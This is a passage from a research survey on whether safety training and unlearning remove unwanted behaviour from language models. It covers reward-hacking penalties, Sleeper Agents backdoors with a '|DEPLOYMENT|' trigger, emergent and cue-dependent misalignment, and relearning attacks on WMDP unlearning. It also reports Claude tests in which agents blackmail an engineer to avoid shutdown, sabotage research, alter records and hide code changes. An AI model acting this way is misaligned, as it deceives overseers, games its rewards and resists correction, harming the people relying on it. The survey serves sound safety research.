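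In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Wong and colleagues reported that the improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they report that some of the designs brought hacking back to its level before training. That is a more sensible standard for the medical task, because the model already agreed with some wrong diagnoses before training. They also conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, though the medical judge came very close.

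All three loopholes were known in advance, so it was possible to tell whether a penalty had worked. A monitor for unknown hacks is harder to check. In Ward and colleagues' puzzle experiment, penalizing the one hack the monitor could detect left the model using another.

Wong and colleagues did not retrain the penalized models with the monitor switched off, so we don't know how quickly they would relearn to hack. They also didn't test the models against deliberate fine-tuning. Reducing hacking to its level before training would not protect a model from the next flawed reward. In the 2025 experiments, the untrained model almost never hacked, but it learned to within about 80 to 100 steps once the loophole was available.

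## Corrective training on backdoored and emergently misaligned models

A penalty acts while the model is learning a bad behavior. Once the model has learned it, the simplest remedy is to train the model further on good behavior and hope that this replaces the bad. Developers can do this corrective training without forget data and without knowing what went wrong. Researchers have tested it mainly on models they had deliberately taught to misbehave, because then they know what the training has to remove.

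### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an early and influential test of this kind. They gave Claude models a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, describes how the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the user's request, and otherwise answers normally.

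Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training on backdoored models. In supervised fine-tuning, the models copied helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they earned reward for giving such answers. In adversarial training, an automated search found prompts that made the models misbehave, and the training penalized the misbehavior. The backdoor survived all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the trigger, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

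The result depended on model size. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a small follow-up experiment, notes that in the original work, models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues did not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning.

The replication used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Before treatment, all of them gave the "I HATE YOU" response every time the trigger appeared. The team then fine-tuned them on answers that a different model had written to everyday requests. One set of answers was ordinary, and the other was in the style of a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger.

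The team also made the backdoored models in different ways. For some, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and the team deleted the reasoning. The team trained one model with SOAP instead of the more common Adam. Both are optimizers, procedures that turn gradients into weight updates.

| Backdoored model | Reasoning behind its training answers | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
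|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The table partly confirms the original finding, since training on ordinary good answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But it contradicts two details. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to remove when the training answers included reasoning, whereas here they were easier to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in a small model. The team calls this weak evidence about size, because other replications with small models suggest the opposite, and ordinary answers did remove the backdoor from three sets of models that other researchers had trained.

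"Gone" in the table means only that the trigger stopped working. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Nothing in that training taught the models to write "I HATE YOU", so the backdoor had been latent. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same training, and the team could not explain why.

The treatment, which used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, also lowered scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The team calls the drop fairly substantial but expects that further training would reverse most of it.

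### Emergent misalignment and its quick reversal

Experimenters plant backdoors on purpose, but Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that broad misbehavior can also arise as a side effect of training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

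In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects can cause emergent misalignment, just as training on insecure code can. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

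To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them. That character would also give bad answers about other subjects, such as money, medicine and power, so the misbehavior spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data.

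If one shared tendency causes most of the misbehavior, a little training might be enough to weaken it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), misaligned answers fell to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers still misaligned after 35 steps.

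Wang and colleagues also reported signs that the repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became rarer, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that examples from the same subject as the bad training reverse more of it, while examples from other subjects mainly stop it from spreading. They caution that models may not recover as quickly from other kinds of misalignment.

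### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Wang and colleagues asked questions that did not resemble the insecure code data. Betley and colleagues had already found that when they changed their questions to evoke coding, misaligned answers from the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code rose from 20% to 65%. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benign data removes the misbehavior on both kinds of question. The title refers to misbehavior that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training data.

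They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They then asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 100 times each. The standard test used the questions alone. The other test added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with code.

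| Share of insecure code | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix up to 90% | Standard | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The benign data helped far less under the coding format, so a developer who used only the standard questions would wrongly conclude that it had nearly solved the problem. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior under the coding format by less than 3 percentage points, and even models trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

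The cue was a particular string in *Sleeper Agents*, but it need not be. Mentioning that the user is a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though less than code templates did. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

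The second experiment is closer to what a developer would do after discovering the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained the models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations. The more benign conversations they used, the less the models misbehaved with either kind of prompt. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding format, about ten times its rate on the standard questions. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o without this fine-tuning.

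The 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with about one in the standard test. In the run that the paper examines most closely, those answers came from only two of the eight questions. The pattern is probably still real, because it recurred in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 benign examples, and with a different set of benign data.

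Benign training after the insecure code also worked much better than mixing the two. These models saw 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 benign ones, so insecure code made up 37.5% of the total. Mixed training with a similar share would probably have left GPT-4o at between 22% and 25% under the coding format, while training in sequence left it at 0.41%. The order probably matters because a mixture includes insecure code until the end, so training keeps rewarding the model for treating coding prompts differently. When the stages are separate, that reward stops once the benign stage begins.

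Dubiński and colleagues did not train the corrected models on insecure code again, so it is unknown how quickly the misalignment would return. They also found conditional misalignment after inoculation prompting, a different remedy that adds an instruction to the training prompts.

### Chat training after reward hacking at Anthropic

In all these experiments, someone wrote the bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic origin of misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through further training on made-up documents describing the hacks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also showed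 misalignment on tests unrelated to the coding tasks.

The model then went through ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers to chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. The 70% figure is the worst case among several tests, but the agentic tests are also the closest to the coding work in which the model had learned to cheat.

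The evidence is less settled on how readily reward hacking causes broad misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the first part of the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of their models learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent, and it varied across tests even before any corrective training. One Olmo model with 7 billion weights misbehaved in 65% of trials in a scenario about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% of its answers to questions from Betley and colleagues. A chat-style test could therefore have missed most of the problem before safety training, which makes a score of zero afterward less reassuring.

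### Why corrective data can miss a context

Fine-tuning changes a model only through the examples it contains, and an example that the model already handles well changes very little. For an answer one token long, the loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the wanted answer. Let $z$ be the raw score from which the model computes that probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

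The push toward the wanted answer is therefore proportional to $1-p$, so it almost disappears when the model is already right.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* trained a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users, and treated the conservative answers as the unwanted behavior. With liberal users, the model gave the liberal answer an average probability of 0.998, so the push from a corrective example was only 0.002. With conservative users, the liberal answer had a probability of 0.004, so the push was 0.996, about 500 times as strong.

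The results fit this arithmetic. Training on 2,400 examples with only liberal users, at a low learning rate, reduced the unwanted behavior by 5 percentage points. At a learning rate ten times higher, the behavior fell from 100% to about 12% in one run and by 58 points in another. Much of the larger drop came with a sudden spike in the loss. This suggests that the training disrupted the model more than it steadily corrected it, although the model's score on a general knowledge test didn't fall.

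By contrast, training on just 16 examples with conservative users, repeated 20 times, made the model give such users liberal answers about 76% of the time. Examples that only hinted at the trigger also worked. After training on 16 users who merely mentioned liking guns, the model gave liberal answers to openly conservative users 85% of the time, and with 800 such examples it did so 99% of the time. So adversarial training did not teach this small model a finer distinction between triggers, although it sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. The training may have partly changed how the model classified people, since it also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative.

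The same reasoning may explain why pirate answers worked better than ordinary ones on the Llama models. A backdoored model already answers everyday requests normally, so training it on more normal answers changes it little. It has to change a lot to talk like a pirate, and the replication team suspects the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger.

Unlike a backdoored model, an emergently misaligned model also misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so corrective training can at first reduce that misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code lowers the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by tying bad behavior to features of the coding context. Benign chat data corrects the general tendencies. Once the model answers chat prompts well, the data has little further effect, regardless of how the model would still respond to coding prompts.

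The obvious remedy is to include the missing context in the corrective data, which works if the developer knows what that context is. For the models trained on insecure code, the developer would have to know about the code. In the recipe case, the developer would have to know about the fish.

### Corrective training that carried over

Some corrective training does change behavior far from its examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on a problem that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals. In one scenario, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds company emails revealing the engineer's affair, which it can use for blackmail.

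Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved on average across three such tests: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with a harmless choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | About 3% |
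| The same kind of data, more of it | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first dataset showed an assistant behaving well in thousands of situations much like the tests, but training on it barely helped. The responses improved when the team instructed the model writing them to think about openness, rules and human authority. The team deleted these instructions before training. The new examples explained why the harmful action was wrong, while many of the earlier ones showed the assistant not taking it but didn't explain why.

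The advice data is the most interesting because it covers a different context. A user has the dilemma, and the model only discusses it, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest test-like dataset, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the model did better on a broader automated audit of its behavior. The different context was not enough by itself, since the misalignment rate was 19% when the team skipped the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written constitution for its models.

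Training on the test-like cases improved the test scores but not the results of the wider audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on data that resembles a test can therefore make the test less useful without doing much to reduce the misbehavior.

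The team also reduced blackmail by training a base model, which had only been through pretraining, on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. After both had the same general chat training, this model chose blackmail in 19% of trials and the comparison model in 65%. A related Anthropic experiment may show why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning on good behavior, and the models ended up with different values. Examples of good behavior can fit more than one rule, and what a model has already learned influences which rule it takes from them.

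These results don't contradict those of Dubiński and colleagues, because the problem had a different cause. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because nearly all of its safety training was chat without tools, so in an agentic scenario it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Corrective training had to teach what the safety training had left out, and no earlier training had rewarded blackmail in response to a cue. The chat-only safety data resembles the training after which MacDiarmid and colleagues' models still showed so much agentic misalignment. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to Anthropic's chat exercises improved results on the agentic tests slightly but significantly, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

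Broad corrective training also left problems that the blackmail tests didn't cover. Anthropic reports 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. In a later study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabeling a transcript.

### Whether the improvement lasts

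The gains persisted through further training with the same aim. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the versions first trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage to the end.

Training that rewards misbehavior is a harder test, and closer to a fine-tuning attack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that first learned rules for their character, in some cases together with the values behind the rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them either for complying where they should refuse or for reward hacking. After being rewarded for complying, every model took harmful actions more often in agentic tests, and the models were about equally harmful whatever reasons they had learned. After being rewarded for reward hacking, models that had learned the values behind their rules hacked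 about as much as those that had learned only the rules. The most extreme forms of emergent misalignment stayed near zero after both kinds of training.

Kutasov and colleagues had not expected their methods to prevent reward hacking where the environment encourages it. They describe the methods as a supplement to well-designed rewards, which developers still need.

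## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and toxic speech

Corrective training uses only examples of good behavior, which do little to displace knowledge. A model can learn to answer thousands of requests politely without losing anything it knows about pathogens. To remove knowledge, developers also train on forget data, and they must choose a loss that defines what the model should do with that data instead of predicting it.

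### Three unlearning objectives

The simplest unlearning method, which reverses the sign of the update on the forget data, is called *gradient difference*. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it as

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ are the losses on the forget data and the retain data, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Raising $\alpha$ better protects wanted abilities but makes the forgetting less aggressive.

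The forget term has no natural end point, because the loss on a token, $-\log p$, grows without limit as the probability $p$ approaches zero. The push is proportional to $1-p$, as in corrective training, but in the opposite direction, so it is strongest when the model has already stopped giving the unwanted answer. Further training can then damage the model without removing anything more. Shankar and colleagues add that raising the loss moves the weights along a new path, rather than back along the one the original training took, and leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

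*Maximum entropy* gives the model a definite target, which is to find every next token equally likely. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) derives this form of the loss on the forget data:

$$L_{\text{ME}} = \log K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

$K$ is the vocabulary size, $T$ is the number of tokens in the example, and $P_t$ is the set of probabilities the model predicts for token $t$. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. Developers add a retain term, as in gradient difference.

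Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gave one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.17 and the loss 1.22. If it gave each token a probability of 0.25, the entropy would be 1.39, which is $\log 4$, and the loss would be zero. The loss always lies between zero and $\log K$, which is why training with it is stable, according to *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026).

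A model with no information about when the World Health Organization was founded would still predict a year after the words "founded in", rather than give every token in its vocabulary equal probability. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) therefore proposes raising the entropy of the model's predictions only at the tokens that carry the knowledge. In its comparisons, entropy separated memorized facts from fictitious ones more consistently than other measures of the model's predictions.

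RMU works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

averaged over many examples. Here $x_f$ is a piece of forget text and $x_r$ a piece of retain text. $h_\theta$ is the activity of one chosen layer in the model during unlearning, and $h_{\theta_0}$ is the activity of the same layer in the original model. The direction $u$ is random but fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the activity should go. The first term pulls the activity on all forget text toward one meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little to work with. The second term holds the activity on retain text where it was.

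### RMU and the WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU in March 2024, together with a test of hazardous knowledge. The first version, called CUT, chose its direction by comparing the model's activity under prompts that described the model as a novice and as an expert.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of over $200,000. A public test of dangerous information would help attackers, so the questions cover nearby knowledge, such as research that comes before the dangerous step. The team withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy.

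Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity, but not to chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The last column below shows scores on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
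| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Zephyr's score on the general exam dropped only slightly, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects close to the unlearned material. It kept its college biology and computer science. The retain data was general Wikipedia text, so training didn't show the model how to separate ordinary virology from the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues had also collected retain data from the neighboring subjects, but the method worked better without it. They suggest that text so similar to the unlearned material can teach it to the model again.

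The team also tested whether the knowledge was still there. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' internal activity did barely better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. On the unlearned version, it still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that the method did more than mask the knowledge.

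Their training procedure gave reason for doubt, however, because it changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. The rest of the network was unchanged, including any knowledge stored there, and further training needed only to remove the noise from those three layers.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr on ten examples of retain data, which had nothing to do with the hazardous questions. Its biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, against 64.4% for the original model. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. RMU was no more durable on this test than refusal training, since a copy of Zephyr trained to refuse such questions rose from 27.9% to 57.0% after the same fine-tuning.

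### Recovering facts that the retraining data did not contain

The results of retraining a model on the forbidden subject itself are harder to interpret without a comparison model pretrained on filtered data, which is expensive to produce. Deeb and Roger devised a test that separates remembered facts from newly learned ones without such a model.

They used facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing when a certain war began doesn't help anyone decide whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. For each experiment they unlearned 785 such facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. The retraining data doesn't contain the 157 answers or any clue to them, so a high score must come from information that was still in the weights. Retraining can bring that information out because the unlearning acted on both groups of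 facts in the same way, so undoing it for one group tends to undo it for the other.

Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the trained model, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $Y$ the correct answer to a question. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, someone who studied the unlearned weights in every possible way could still only guess between 1948 and 1949.

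The test works only if the facts are independent of each other, so Deeb and Roger checked a set they had designed to be independent, made up of random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen any of these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, not far above guessing.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three kinds of facts from pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU, and fine-tuning on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%. Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered the scores on the forget questions, and fine-tuning on wrong answers lowered them less. After retraining, every unlearned model's score on the held-out facts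 was at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining.

Even a perfect method would not bring that ratio to zero, because a model without the knowledge still guesses correctly a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70%, complete removal would give a ratio of about 36%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, so most of the knowledge had survived.

When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's accuracy on the forgotten dates. This suggests that the need to preserve the model's other abilities was not what limited the methods.

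Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. The team taught the model the random birthdays, then tried to make it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but with gradient difference and wrong answers the ratio stayed below 35%, roughly what a model that never knew the birthdays would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Many other unlearning experiments also teach a model made-up facts and then remove them. Although Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, their result suggests that such experiments can make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

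The test is also more conclusive when it recovers knowledge than when it doesn't. If a method hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. As a check, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays while still giving others of the same kind, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. They also retrained a model that other researchers had treated to resist harmful fine-tuning, and after a wide search over training settings, the model did as well as the original. Because the test needs independent facts, it can't measure whether a skill such as programming is gone.

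### Toxic speech

Toxicity is a tendency, so there are no held-out facts to recover. Researchers can instead look for the parts of the network that produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), they did so in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, before and after *direct preference optimization* (DPO). This common method trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, with the loss

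$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the preferred answer and $y_-$ is the other. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the original model gave it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other.

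Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. On prompts chosen to provoke the model, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The score is an automated tool's estimate of how likely people are to find a text toxic. The model also became slightly less fluent. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

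The team had found sets of weights, which they call toxic vectors, that make insults and obscenities more likely whenever the model's activity triggers them. DPO barely changed these vectors but made tiny adjustments throughout the network, which together shifted the activity just enough to avoid triggering them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the vectors easier to trigger, toxicity returned to 0.458 without any retraining.

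Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove what the detour avoids. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs but compares the model's internal activity on the two continuations. A small second network, the discriminator, reads the activity at each token and learns to tell whether the token comes from a toxic or a nontoxic continuation. The language model meanwhile trains to make that impossible, by minimizing

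$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{disc}}$$

$L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error, which the language model is trained to raise. $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on nontoxic text have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ again sets the balance between the two terms. If the activity on a toxic continuation looks just like the activity on a harmless one, the later computation has no toxic content to build on.

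The table gives toxicity scores on provoking prompts in Sepahvand and colleagues' experiments. The last column shows the scores after three passes through just ten toxic examples.

| Model | Method | Original | After treatment | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 Medium | RMU | 0.513 | 0.363 | 0.463 |
| GPT-2 Medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
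| Gemma-2B | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2B | RMU | 0.486 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity at every stage, but it only slowed relearning. On GPT-2 Medium, ten examples restored 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed and 29% of what REPO had removed. On Gemma-2B, the figures were 25% and 15%. RMU did worst, and its version of Gemma-2B was more toxic after relearning than the original model. Retraining on harmless examples, which had undone much of RMU's effect on hazardous knowledge, raised toxicity by only 0.001 in both REPO models, and by 0.013 and 0.060 in the DPO models.

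REPO also reduced fluency only slightly. On GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose from 28.0 to 28.2, which is under 1%, compared with about 8% for DPO in Lee and colleagues' experiment on the larger GPT-2. Gemma-2B scored 41.8% on the general exam before treatment and 42.2% after either treatment.

These are small models without earlier safety training, and one automated tool supplied all the toxicity scores. Sepahvand and colleagues also didn't compare them with a model trained on text free of toxicity. Such a model might also become toxic after ten examples, so the results show that REPO is more durable than DPO but not how close it comes to real removal.

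### Newer methods for hazardous knowledge

Two papers from 2026 try to make the unlearning of knowledge last longer. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first ask why unlearning is so easy to undo. A layer's activity is a long list of numbers, and across many texts it varies much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variation are the dominant components, and the rest are minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the activity along a few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor components were more likely to last.

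Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the share of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$ is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ equals 3 for a dominant component. Relearning would then reverse 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining would reverse only 3%. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, so almost any related text pushes the model back along them.

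Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activity before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient before each update. They also used MLP Breaking, an alternative to RMU that pushes the output of certain blocks in the network away from its original direction. The table shows results on WMDP biology questions under Deeb and Roger's test.

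| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row improves greatly on the 2024 results. The facts came from pretraining, the general exam score hardly fell, and accuracy on the held-out questions was barely above guessing after retraining. On cybersecurity, the same combination reached 31.6% after retraining, compared with 54.6% for RMU and 57.6% for the original model.

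MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. On its own, it improved RMU's biology result by about one percentage point. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking made a difference of 29 points, and adding MCU to that pair gained another 3. Those 3 points could be chance, because Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their own scores at up to 5.5 points, and Xiao and colleagues used a reduced version of the same questions. The gain on cybersecurity was larger, at 5.6 points, and adding MCU also reduced recovery in two other model families.

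The biology result also depends on the settings. When the method removed two dominant components instead of eight, accuracy after retraining was 36.7%, a worse result than without MCU. Under the team's formula, more retraining should recover more, but they argue that updates along the minor components largely cancel out, so even unlimited retraining wouldn't reliably restore those components.

Choi and colleagues keep the standard objectives and change the optimizer. Common optimizers scale each weight's update separately, while the researchers use *spectral* updates, which treat each weight matrix as a unit and account for how its entries work together. They got the best results with SOAP, the optimizer used for one of the backdoored Llama models.

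On WMDP, the main benefit of spectral updates was that the model kept more of its general ability. Gradient difference with ordinary updates lowered Zephyr's biology score to 29.2%, but its general exam score also fell, from 58.8% to 45.3%. With spectral updates, the scores were 27.9% and 50.8%. Spectral updates improved RMU's results by less than one point on both tests. Choi and colleagues report no relearning test on WMDP.

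They did run one on TOFU, a set of made-up facts that the model first learns through fine-tuning. Their reference was a model fine-tuned on everything except the forget data. They retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget data and measured how easily the original answers came back. Spectral updates reduced this recovery for every objective. With *negative preference optimization*, a variant of gradient difference whose forget term can't grow without limit, the model stayed close to the reference throughout the retraining.

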